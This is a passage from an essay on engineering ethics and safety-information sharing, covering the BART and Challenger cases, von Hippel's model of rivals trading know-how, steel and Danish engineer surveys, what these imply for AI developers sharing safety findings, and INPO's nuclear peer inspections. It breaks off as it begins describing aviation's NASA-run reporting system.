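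Engineers still had to be faithful agents, but, as ASCE (2014) explains, that duty could no longer override public safety. The Engineers' Council also published guidelines for putting the new rule into practice. If someone overruled an engineer's safety judgement, the engineer was to warn the employer or client and, where appropriate, "notify other proper authority". Engineers were also to try to provide published standards and test methods so that the public could understand how safe a product was. But a society could adopt the short list of duties without the guidelines.

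Newer codes do not always rank safety first. In February 2026, the Engineering Council, which regulates engineers in Britain, and the Royal Academy of Engineering issued the *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession*. They ask engineers to make health and safety "a leading priority", to report unsafe practice inside or outside their workplace, and to consider the risks of artificial intelligence. They describe the statement's contents as principles, "not rules". An engineer in a dispute with an employer would probably find "paramount" easier to rely on than "a leading priority".

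### Why an engineer would follow a code

Engineering societies rarely punish members who break their codes, so engineers need some other reason to risk their jobs to follow one. The philosopher Michael Davis offered a reason in his 1991 essay *Thinking Like an Engineer*, which the Online Ethics Center republished in 2009, and in his work with Luegenbiehl.

Davis treats a code as a kind of agreement among engineers. An employer may ask an engineer to approve a profitable but dangerous design. If she objects only as a matter of personal conscience, the employer can treat her scruples as a weakness and replace her with someone more willing. If every engineer is expected to refuse, she can object as an engineer, and her replacement should object too. She benefits when other engineers keep to the agreement, so she cannot fairly make an exception for herself when it becomes a burden.

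The agreement is not a literal contract. In *Ethics and engineering*, Davis imagines an engineer who protests that he never promised to follow the code. The profession replies that he committed himself when he claimed to be an engineer. Davis thinks this is fair because people who call themselves engineers benefit from the trust others have earned.

Davis's argument depends on most engineers following the code, and he accepts that nobody would have a professional reason to follow one that engineers generally ignored. Even a code that most engineers follow may do little to stop a determined employer, although it would still help an engineer explain her refusal. If an employer can ask five engineers in turn, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to sign, the chance that at least one signs is 41 per cent. That chance falls to about 5 per cent if each engineer has only a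 1 per cent chance of agreeing, and rises to 97 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance.

What a code requires can also be unclear. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's later book, thought that judging engineering by its codes led to conflicting results. Davis and Luegenbiehl themselves found that the main American codes did not define "the public". Hardly any danger would count if the term meant everyone at once, since few dangers affect everybody equally. But if it meant any single person, engineers could hardly build an aeroplane or a tunnel.

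### The BART engineers

Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a new railway around San Francisco, came to think that its automatic train control system had problems. The computer scientist Stephen Unger, who took up their case within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), tells the story in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*.

Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had been sending his managers memos since 1969. In one, he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the system was in full operation. Blankenzee, a programmer, raised similar concerns, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to how BART and its consultants were supervising installation and testing.

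Late in 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who took their concerns to other directors and then to the press. The board sided with management in February 1972. Managers worked out who had gone to Helix and dismissed all three in early March, without giving written reasons.

BART opened its first line in September. Three weeks later, a train ran past the end of the line at Fremont and injured several passengers. IEICE, Japan's institute of electronics engineers, attributes the accident to a short-circuited transistor, which turned a command to slow down into one to speed up. A state investigation and several independent studies broadly confirmed the three engineers' concerns.

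The National Society of Professional Engineers already described the public welfare as "paramount" in its code, and told engineers to notify the proper authority of dangers. Unger concluded that the three had acted as the code required. The California Society of Professional Engineers tried to help them by investigating and sending a report to the state senate, which led to the state inquiry. But it could not get BART's top managers to meet with it, and it never carried out its plans to go to court.

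In November 1972 the California society's central committee accused a local chapter that had supported the engineers of unethical conduct, under an older clause against criticising other engineers. It later withdrew the accusation and commended the chapter. Roy Anderson, one of the chapter's leaders, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether engineering societies could protect members who acted on their codes. Judging by the BART case, he thought they probably could not.

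The three engineers sued for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE filed a brief asking the court to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety. Dismissing an engineer for keeping that promise would then break the contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000. The engineers were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they had prompted Helix to act. They accepted, so the court never ruled on IEEE's argument.

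This is a hard case for Davis. The engineers did what their profession expected, and others in the profession supported them, but they still lost their jobs. They also couldn't stop the project by refusing to take part, because BART did not need their approval to run trains. A professional agreement to refuse unsafe work gives engineers much less power when an employer can proceed without them.

### The Challenger launch

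NASA needed its contractor's approval to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended a delay. The rubber rings that sealed the joints between sections of each booster had eroded on earlier flights, most severely on the coldest one. The forecast was for temperatures close to freezing, and Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F (4°C).

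Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with his engineers. NASA officials said they were "appalled" by the evidence behind the recommendation and pressed Thiokol to reconsider. Lund's boss, Jerald Mason, looked at the evidence again and decided the seals should hold. Another vice-president was willing to sign the approval only if Lund agreed. Lund repeated his objections, but changed his mind after Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

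Luegenbiehl and Davis take the unanimous recommendation as a sign that Thiokol's engineers put safety first. In their view, the engineers had a right to expect Lund's support, and he let them down by thinking as a manager. The explanation is persuasive, but Davis used Challenger to develop his argument, so the case is not an independent test of it. The case also shows that unanimity did little to protect the engineers' refusal once the decision rested with one person. A company could make such a refusal harder to overturn by requiring several people to approve a launch, including some who report to different bosses.

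Lund would have found only limited help in the codes. The astronauts worked for Thiokol's client, so it was unclear whether they were members of "the public". They presumably depended on engineers to judge the seals, which is a good reason to include them. The seals also had no accepted safety standard for use in such cold weather. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers had told members to guard against conditions "dangerous or threatening to life" in work for which they were responsible. Luegenbiehl and Davis think this clause would have settled Lund's duty, but the society had since dropped it.

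### Licences and the industrial exemption

An engineer who breaks an engineering society's code risks little more than the disapproval of colleagues, but a state can take away an engineer's licence. Wyoming passed the first American engineering licence law in 1907 and Montana the last in 1947, according to Decatur Professional Development (2025). Licensed engineers put their seal on plans, and a state can hold them to account for those plans. Missouri's attorney general, for example, brought a case against the structural engineers whom the state held responsible for the 1981 collapse of walkways at a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people.

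Most American engineers are not licensed. Many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, on the view that the company is responsible for what it sells. *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society* (Elden) quotes Paul Spinden, who led the Missouri case, calling this "the exception that swallowed a profession". Engineers who work for manufacturers are the most likely to have to choose between a product's safety and their employer's profits, yet licensing boards often have no authority over them. Software engineers mostly work under similar conditions, and attempts to license them have run into the same problem.

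Britain uses a public register instead. To become a Chartered Engineer, a person must belong to an approved professional institution and show competence and a commitment to act with integrity in the public interest, as the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026) explains. Employers can treat the title as evidence of these qualities, but holding it does not allow an engineer to veto an employer's decisions.

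A licence does not protect an engineer's job either. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) describes David Monts, a licensed electrical engineer whose employer dismissed him for exposing safety risks and code violations that senior managers had ordered. After the BART case, IEEE set up a committee in 1978 to discipline members and to recommend help for those whose employers had punished them for following its code. *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* (ETHW), written by a member who wanted IEEE to do more, reviews the society's three major support cases. In each case, IEEE stepped in only after the engineer had lost the job. Its board later restricted such support.

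The boiler laws avoided part of this problem because they applied to the product. A state inspector could reject an unsafe boiler whether or not its designer was licensed, and the designer did not have to risk losing their job by reporting it.

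## When rivals gain by trading know-how: the steel mill studies

Early codes of ethics restricted what engineers could publish, but in the 1980s engineers at competing American steel mills regularly told one another trade secrets, with their managers' knowledge and approval. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) describes this trade and offers a simple model of when a firm gains from it. The engineers were trading know-how, the practical skill that they carry in their heads and that their employers often treat as secret.

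### Eleven steel firms

The mills were minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. About 40 American firms ran about 60 of them. Von Hippel picked the four firms with the largest capacity and six others at random. He asked each whether it knew of a firm that behaved differently. Some named Quanex, of Houston, so he added it as the eleventh. He spoke, mostly by telephone, with plant managers and others who knew the manufacturing process. He asked what know-how they had developed, whether they traded it with competitors and what they held back.

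All ten firms in the original sample traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help the competitor set up unfamiliar equipment. Much of their know-how concerned small refinements. One firm, for example, was testing a flatter furnace roof that it hoped would speed up loading.

These firms could keep a secret when they wanted to. One kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a shape that some customers wanted. By comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost about $284 to make in 1981. The firm apparently lost its advantage when production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department. Staff usually traded know-how more carefully. Managers insisted that exchanges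 had to be reciprocal, and Chaparral, one of the four largest firms, let in visitors only from plants that admitted its own people.

Quanex did not trade know-how and allowed no plant visits. It told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some of them disputed this. It also said that its real competitors were makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal.

The sample was small, and von Hippel had to rely on what managers told him. He could check who had invented something by asking other firms, but he could not check who had told whom about it. Still, managers at ten firms independently gave detailed and very similar accounts. In pilot interviews in other industries, trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a wood product like plywood, but rare or absent among firms that worked with powdered metals.

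### How an engineer decides

Engineers met at conferences and remembered who was good at what. An engineer with a difficult problem would then call someone with the right expertise at another firm. The person who took the call refused to help if the answer was vital to their own firm's position. If it was useful but not vital, and the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to return the favour one day, they helped or suggested someone else. Some even ran a computer simulation for the caller. Nobody kept a record of favours, but callers felt strongly that they owed something in return. The laser builders whom Harry Collins studied also preferred to help people who had something to offer.

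In one case, an aerospace engineer was struggling to make a part precisely enough from a new composite material. He called a colleague at a rival firm, who told him what that firm had learned about mould design and processing temperatures. The engineer's own firm was already making the part, though it had to scrap many, and it could have found the answer itself with enough time and money. Von Hippel thought most proprietary know-how was like this.

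A telephone call also costs much less than negotiating a licence, so informal trading suits small pieces of know-how. Oil and chemical companies told von Hippel that they used formal licences because their know-how was worth so much. But informal trading excludes firms with nothing to offer, unlike Lean's Engine Reporter, which any Cornish mine could read.

### The model

Suppose two rival firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks, and both pieces are equally valuable. A firm earns R from a piece of know-how that its rival also has, and R + ΔR from one that it alone has. Each firm decides whether to share, which gives four possible results for the first firm.

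| What the two firms do | First firm's payoff | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First withholds, rival shares | t = 2R + ΔR | 24 | 35 |
| Both share | r = 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Both withhold | p = R + ΔR | 14 | 25 |
| First shares, rival withholds | s = R | 10 | 10 |

If both firms share, each has two non-exclusive pieces of know-how and earns 2R. If both withhold, each has only its own piece and earns R + ΔR because that piece is exclusive. A firm that withholds while its rival shares earns the most, 2R + ΔR, because it gains the rival's know-how and keeps its own exclusive. Its rival has only its own piece, which is no longer exclusive, and earns R.

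With R at 10 and ΔR at 4, a firm that deals with its rival only once should withhold. It gets 24 instead of 20 if the rival shares, and 14 instead of 10 if the rival withholds. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 14 when they could have had 20 by sharing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate but both do worse if both refuse.

Repeated dealings change this, because a firm that withholds today may get no help tomorrow. Over ten deals, two firms that always share earn 200 each. If a firm withholds the first time and its rival then stops sharing, it earns 24 once and 14 nine times, or 150 in total. Taking turns exploiting each other would also earn the firms less than sharing, since 24 and 10 average 17 per deal, compared with 20.

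Sharing has this long-run advantage whenever R exceeds ΔR, because two firms that share then earn more (2R) than two that withhold (R + ΔR). How far R must exceed ΔR depends on how likely the firms are to deal again. A firm that withholds gains ΔR once but, if that ends the relationship, loses R − ΔR in every later deal. So sharing pays if the chance of another deal is always at least ΔR divided by R, which is 40 per cent in this example.

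When ΔR is 15, two firms earn 25 each if both withhold their know-how and 20 each if both share it. They then have no reason to share, however many times they expect to deal with each other.

### Why timing matters

Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, then resumed after the award. Secrecy was temporarily worth much more because rivals that could normally work out the know-how themselves didn't have time to do so before bids were due. In the example, ΔR might rise from 4 to 15 and then fall back.

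*Cooperation Between Competing Firms*, an earlier paper by von Hippel (1986), describes similar behavior among geologists at competing oil companies. They often traded data, because a company could hire a contractor to collect the same data within a few weeks. They stopped trading data on any land that would be auctioned before a contractor could finish.

Nobody has measured R or ΔR in any of these cases, and von Hippel called his evidence anecdotal. Without measurements, one can easily explain any trade afterwards by assuming that ΔR was low, or any refusal by assuming it was high. The aerospace and oil cases are more persuasive than the rest because the engineers' behaviour changed when only the time available had changed.

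The 1986 paper also describes large, innovative firms that seemed to suppress trading, including IBM in computers and Kraft in cheese. They may have felt they had little to learn or wanted to protect their lead. If a leader has 11 pieces of know-how and its rival has 10, and each gives the other ten new pieces, the leader then has 21 and the rival 20. The lead shrinks from 10 per cent to 5 per cent even though every trade was equal. The largest steel firms did trade, but they chose partners that knew as much as they did.

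### Knowledge of safety hazards

Von Hippel thought that firms could sometimes benefit when their rivals learned what they knew. One example in his 1986 paper was chemical companies telling one another about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic by-product of making some weedkillers. He listed this as know-how with "negative competitive value", so ΔR would be below zero in the model. Suppose R is 10 and ΔR is −2. If its rival shares, a firm earns 20 by sharing and 18 by withholding. If its rival withholds, the firm earns 10 by sharing and 8 by withholding. The firm does better by sharing in both cases, even if the two never deal again.

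He did not explain why, but an accident at one firm can bring lawsuits, regulation and public distrust on the whole industry. Judge Pratt (1983), in *In Re Agent Orange Prod. Liab. Litig*, describes an exchange of this kind. In the 1950s, workers at the German company Boehringer developed chloracne, a skin disease, while making a chemical that Dow Chemical also produced. Boehringer asked Dow for help, and in 1955 Dow sent a data sheet on the hazards and its own precautions. Two years later, Boehringer in return told Dow how to make the chemical without producing the substances that caused the disease.

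### A survey of 294 managers

In *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (1990), Stephan Schrader tested whether steel managers made decisions as von Hippel suggested. In August 1987 he sent a questionnaire to 477 middle-level technical managers at American minimills and specialty steel firms. He received usable replies from 294, or 65.6 per cent of those he reached.

Of these managers, 83 per cent had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm in the past year. Only 2 per cent of those who had been asked for information had never given any. Sixty-one per cent rated colleagues at other firms as an important source, and the only source that managers rated significantly higher on average was colleagues at their own firm. The 83 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Quanex's claim that specialty steel makers kept their secrets, although it combines specialty firms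 with minimills and could hide a difference between them.

Schrader did not ask managers how they usually behaved, since people tend to describe themselves as more sensible than they are. He asked half of them about the last time they had given information and the other half about the last time they had refused. This gave him 119 cases of sharing and 85 refusals to compare. Managers were more likely to share if:

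- the other firm was not a direct competitor
- the caller could easily get the answer elsewhere
- the information mattered less to their own firm
- the caller knew a lot and seemed likely to return the favour

Whether the caller was a friend made no significant difference to whether people shared information, though friendship may have influenced whom people felt able to call. Probably 29.4 per cent of the cases of sharing involved competitors. Schrader inferred this from whether the firms sold similar products to the same customers, because asking directly had put people off in a trial run.

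Schrader classed information that helped a firm meet safety and environmental regulations as a domain of low competitive importance, along with information on maintenance and simpler production. Managers seemed more willing to share this information, but the result was statistically significant only when he included cases with estimated answers. Information that improved the quality of the steel was more sensitive because mills competed on quality.

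The industry also had ways to discourage cheating. By custom, a firm that received information did not pass it to a third firm, but could say whom to ask. News of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly, so a manager who refused to return a favour could lose several sources at once.

Managers at firms that took part in informal exchange rated their firm's economic success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 at firms that did not. This is weak evidence that trading made firms successful, because the same people reported both the trading and the success, and because successful firms have more know-how to offer. Schrader also warned that the results might differ in industries where people change jobs often, which is a serious limitation in applying them to AI.

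### Danish telephone engineers

Dahl and Pedersen, in *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters*, studied an industry with newer technology. At the end of 2001, they and two colleagues surveyed engineers at 19 wireless communications firms around Aalborg, in northern Denmark. They sent 791 questionnaires and got 346 back.

Seventy-six per cent of the engineers had an informal contact at another local firm, most commonly a former colleague. Forty-one per cent of those engineers, or about 30 per cent of the whole sample, learned things from their contacts that they used in their jobs. Most of what they learned was general, but 12 per cent of the engineers with contacts received technical knowledge about new products, which a firm would presumably want to keep from its competitors.

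These figures are lower than Schrader's, but Schrader asked managers whether they had given any information in the past year, while Dahl and Pedersen asked engineers whether they had received anything useful. In the Danish survey, engineers in management were also more likely than those in research and development to learn something from their contacts (55 per cent against 36 per cent).

Dahl and Pedersen cite a study by Francesco Lissoni that found less sharing among engineers in the mechanical industry around Brescia, Italy. Only 18 per cent of the engineers he surveyed had technical discussions with engineers at other firms, and he concluded that they exchanged little beyond generic advice. Dahl and Pedersen suggest that the Danish firms shared more because they were closer together and used the same core technology. If they are right, AI developers should have plenty to tell one another,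 since they also work on similar technology and many are in the same area.

About 16 per cent of the Danish engineers had signed a non-compete clause, which limits an engineer's freedom to work for a competitor after leaving a job. Of those who had signed, 63 per cent had an informal contact, compared with 79 per cent of the others. Dahl and Pedersen took this to mean that restrictive firms succeeded in limiting contact. The clauses may not have been the cause, because firms that use them may discourage contact in other ways or hire people who have fewer contacts to begin with.

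### Applying the model to AI developers

None of these researchers studied AI developers, so what follows is an inference from their work.

A list of attacks on AI models probably has a low ΔR. If a developer finds prompts that make chatbots explain how to build a weapon, rivals may well soon see the same prompts from the same attackers, and few customers would choose a chatbot because it resists one more attack. R may be fairly high, because each company can use the list to protect its own model. Companies already share some information about attacks. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information on attempts to copy their models by training others on their outputs. This fits the model of know-how trading, but it shows only that rivals will cooperate against a common threat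 to their profits, and they may be less eager when the threat is mainly to other people.

A training method that makes a model both safer and more capable probably has a high ΔR. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents but also make the model more useful to customers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation on safety could help a rival advance its capabilities. The paper is about rival countries, but companies have the same reason to hesitate. A developer might still share part of what it knows, such as a test that detects a safety problem, while keeping secret the training method that fixes it.

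A race to release new models would raise ΔR, as an approaching contract did in aerospace. If a rival needs two months to rediscover a method, keeping it secret matters little in a quiet year but could matter a lot when both companies plan to launch next month. A developer may be least willing to share a safety finding when it is most urgent. Aerospace engineers could resume trading after the contract was awarded, but AI developers release models so often that the next race may begin before the last one has ended.

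### Harm to outsiders, larger groups and individual engineers

Von Hippel's model counts only what the two firms earn. With R at 10 and ΔR at 15, each firm is better off if both withhold, even if sharing would have prevented an accident that cost the public 1,000. The result changes if the firms bear enough of the cost themselves. If a firm expects to lose 12 from an accident its secrecy would cause, it gains only 3 (15 − 12) by keeping the secret, so sharing is again more profitable over repeated dealings. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that face a shared danger of this kind. Each company earns less as its rival becomes more capable, but their common interest in avoiding disaster can lead both to slow down.

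Rivals can also tell one another about a hazard while hiding it from outsiders. In 1964, more than 40 workers at Dow's plant in Midland, Michigan, developed chloracne. Dow traced the disease to dioxin and reported the outbreak to the state health department. In March 1965 it invited three competitors to discuss the danger. Time's *Memos of 1965 meeting hint at company's fears* called the meeting "a highly unusual gathering". Dow told the competitors that precautions were necessary and that it had found high levels of dioxin in some other companies' weedkillers. According to Pratt, nobody from the government was invited. A Dow scientist's letter that June showed the company feared government control of the industry and hoped to solve the problem without regulation. The scientist told the recipient not to pass the information on.

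Dow began supplying the military with Agent Orange, which contained one of these weedkillers, in September 1965. Pratt was summarising evidence before a trial, not making findings of fact. He also noted that the government had considerable evidence of its own about dioxin, and that Dow claimed to have warned officials in 1967. The meeting may well have protected chemical workers at all four companies, but people outside the companies never heard the warning, so it could not help them.

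The model also has only two firms, while several developers compete at the frontier of AI. Von Hippel expected a secret to lose value as more firms learned it, so having more rivals can make sharing easier. If four of five developers already know about a weakness, they lose little by telling the fifth. But a larger group has more trouble dealing with members that don't share. When there are only two firms and one stops sharing, the other can stop too. If five developers pool their findings and one contributes nothing, the others must find a way to exclude it without giving up the pool. Developers in a pool may also agree to trade only among themselves, as von Hippel noted some firms do, which would leave smaller developers without the knowledge.

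Finally, the model assumes that a firm and its engineers have the same interests. An engineer may help a rival's staff partly to improve his or her own chances of a job there. Von Hippel thought this need not hurt the employer, since nobody wants to hire a person who betrays secrets. AI staff may also share a finding because they think it will prevent serious harm, even if sharing it hurts their company. Others may withhold one because they own stock in the company or fear dismissal. In the example where ΔR is 4, a developer gains 6 per deal if both companies share instead of withholding, but an engineer who could be fired for sharing may still decide against it.

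## Industry safety bodies in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

When many rivals pool what they know, someone has to deal with those that do not cooperate. Some industries have given this job to a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry runs or funds to set rules for its members and check that they follow them. American nuclear utilities created one after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and chemical companies tried a looser version after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984. In aviation, the US government set up a system in 1976 that gave pilots some protection from punishment when they reported their mistakes.

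### A warning that stayed at one plant

About 18 months before Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, went against his training, worked out what was happening and prevented any damage to the reactor. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter critical of nuclear regulation, points out that nobody passed on the lesson of this near miss to the rest of the industry. On 28 March 1979, essentially the same failure occurred at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise that they only had to shut off the stuck valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

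Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, nuclear utilities had little to do with one another. Officials told Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the industry's response, that each had behaved like an "island unto itself". The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards. By December 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

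Much of what outsiders know about the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) comes from its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The chapter considered whether oil companies should copy INPO. Every company that runs an American commercial nuclear plant had belonged to INPO since it began. In 2010 the members were 26 utilities with 104 reactors, and they paid its $99 million budget, just under $1 million per reactor. Their chief executives fill most of the seats on INPO's board.

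### How peers inspect a plant

INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of up to 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest work at other plants and join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two writing up its findings. On site, it watches operators at work on a control-room simulator and examines maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training. It also looks at how well the plant learns from its own mistakes.

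The team judges the plant against broad objectives that often demand more than the law does. Its report lists strengths and areas for improvement, the plant's managers commit to specific repairs or changes, and the next team checks whether they worked. INPO also grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a grade of 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

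A separate board accredits each plant's training programmes, and utility staff hold at most two of its five seats. In 2006 the board reviewed 160 programmes and put 12 on probation.

The visitors learn from inspections too. Utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, and each saw how another plant did the work. Like the physicists who visited a laboratory with a working laser, they could pick up habits that nobody had written down. The contacts also continue after the visit. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how a reactor operator at River Bend, a plant owned by Entergy, called an engineer he had met on an industry committee. The engineer, Ed McVey, worked for a competitor, Exelon. With his managers' support, he spent a week at River Bend advising its staff.

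### How a failure at one plant reaches the others

A nuclear plant that has a breakdown or a near miss reports it to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), typically within 50 days. INPO's analysts decide how serious it was and whether it could happen elsewhere. If it could, they send the other plants a report. The most serious reports contain recommendations that every member must consider and act on, and inspectors check on their next visit that the plant has done so. Analysts also prepare short briefings on past mistakes for workers to read just before starting a particular job.

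American plants submit more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 each. INPO gives the example of a plant that found scoring on a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, damage that could have stopped the generator from working. Other plants then inspected their own generators before any of them failed. In another case, inspectors checking whether a plant had followed earlier recommendations found a transformer that was likely to fail catastrophically.

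Under INPO's rules, members do not share cost data or plans for selling electricity, and they promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. When an inspection produces a lesson for everyone, INPO posts it without the plant's name. In terms of von Hippel's model of know-how trading, these rules exclude most of the information that a firm would profit from keeping to itself.

Davis-Besse provided another warning in 2002, when workers discovered that corrosion had eaten into the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO attributed this partly to a poor safety culture at the plant, and says every American nuclear station carried out the recommendations that followed. This time the lesson reached other plants, but more than twenty years of INPO membership had not prevented the damage at Davis-Besse.

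### Chief executives, insurers and the regulator

Each year INPO's president privately shows the utilities' chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. The chief executives have a practical reason to care about one another's grades, and they sometimes lend staff to a struggling plant.

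A poor INPO rating costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is allowed to see INPO's ratings and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. INPO can also suspend a member that ignores it, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

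INPO did not have this authority from the start. Wallace (2011), who was an executive at one of the utilities, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged the institute during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more power.

The Peach Bottom case, at a plant in Pennsylvania, established INPO's reputation. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. INPO scheduled more inspections and wrote more letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, INPO convened a panel, which condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.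 Pressure from other utilities had not been enough until the NRC used its power to stop the plant from earning money.

### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees called the success of self-regulation in the nuclear industry surprising. He attributed it to the danger each utility posed to the rest, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. This had happened after Three Mile Island, when, according to Wallace, utilities cancelled 100 new plants and the United States issued no new licence for 32 years.

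Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors must contribute. Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and thinks the utilities understood what it meant only after Three Mile Island. It gave them a financial reason to help badly run plants. They also had little to lose commercially by helping, because in 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area and did not compete for customers.

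Shared danger gave the utilities a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why they waited until 1979, since an accident at one plant would have endangered the others in 1978 too. They seem to have built a strong institution only after seeing what an accident could do to them.

### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants improved on almost every measure INPO tracks. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year, and by 2007 the median was above 91 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents both fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

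These gains are real, but they have several other possible explanations. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Utilities replaced worn equipment such as steam generators, and INPO accepts that this helped. Devanney credits INPO with much of the rise in output but attributes much of the rest, in the 1980s, to growing demand for electricity, which led utilities that had built more plants than they needed to run them harder.

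Output is also a doubtful measure of safety. An NRC study found no relationship between five safety indicators and either how many hours plants ran or how often they were out of service. A plant that runs without interruption may be well maintained, or its managers may be putting off repairs.

Meltdowns would be a better measure, but they are too rare to show whether safety improved. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and they ran for roughly 3,000 more by 2010 without another meltdown. If the risk had stayed at one in 400 reactor-years, seven or eight more meltdowns would have been likely. But one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. If the true risk was always one in 2,000, the 1979 accident was bad luck, and the chance of no meltdown in the next 3,000 reactor-years was about 22 per cent.

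Every utility joined INPO, so its members can't be compared with non-members. The best evidence for INPO therefore comes from specific cases, such as the diesel generators that other plants checked in time. INPO probably made plants safer, since it found specific faults and had ways to get them fixed, but how much of the overall improvement it caused is unknown.

### Secrecy and reliance on the industry

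People who live near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade. Members must keep inspection reports confidential and try to keep INPO's documents out of court. The case for secrecy is that managers will discuss weaknesses more openly if reporters and opposing lawyers cannot read about them. But outsiders then have to trust a body that the industry pays for. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether such a body can be impartial, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

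INPO's success could also encourage the regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1990s report by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself. It cited congressional auditors' finding that plant operators, not the NRC, had first identified all 16 significant events reported for 1993. That is limited evidence, since operators are at the plant every day and ought to notice problems first. POGO's stronger evidence was that 76 high-priority safety improvements had still not been made, at 62 or more plants. Steam generator tubes had kept rupturing at six plants after the NRC declared the problem resolved in 1988. Self-regulation had not dealt with the problem quickly either, since INPO began special visits to check steam generators in 1996, at the industry's request.

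Inspectors also depend on what workers are willing to tell them. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, safety problems built up for years because workers feared managers would retaliate if they reported them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record, and the cost of repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted it. The owner belonged to INPO, like every other utility, but a team that visits for two weeks every two years can easily miss problems that employees are afraid to report.

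### Aviation: reports from individuals

Aviation addressed this problem by protecting people who report hazards. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood the controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

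The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report such mistakes in 1975. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works as follows:

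1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends a report to NASA, without going through the FAA or an employer. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip.
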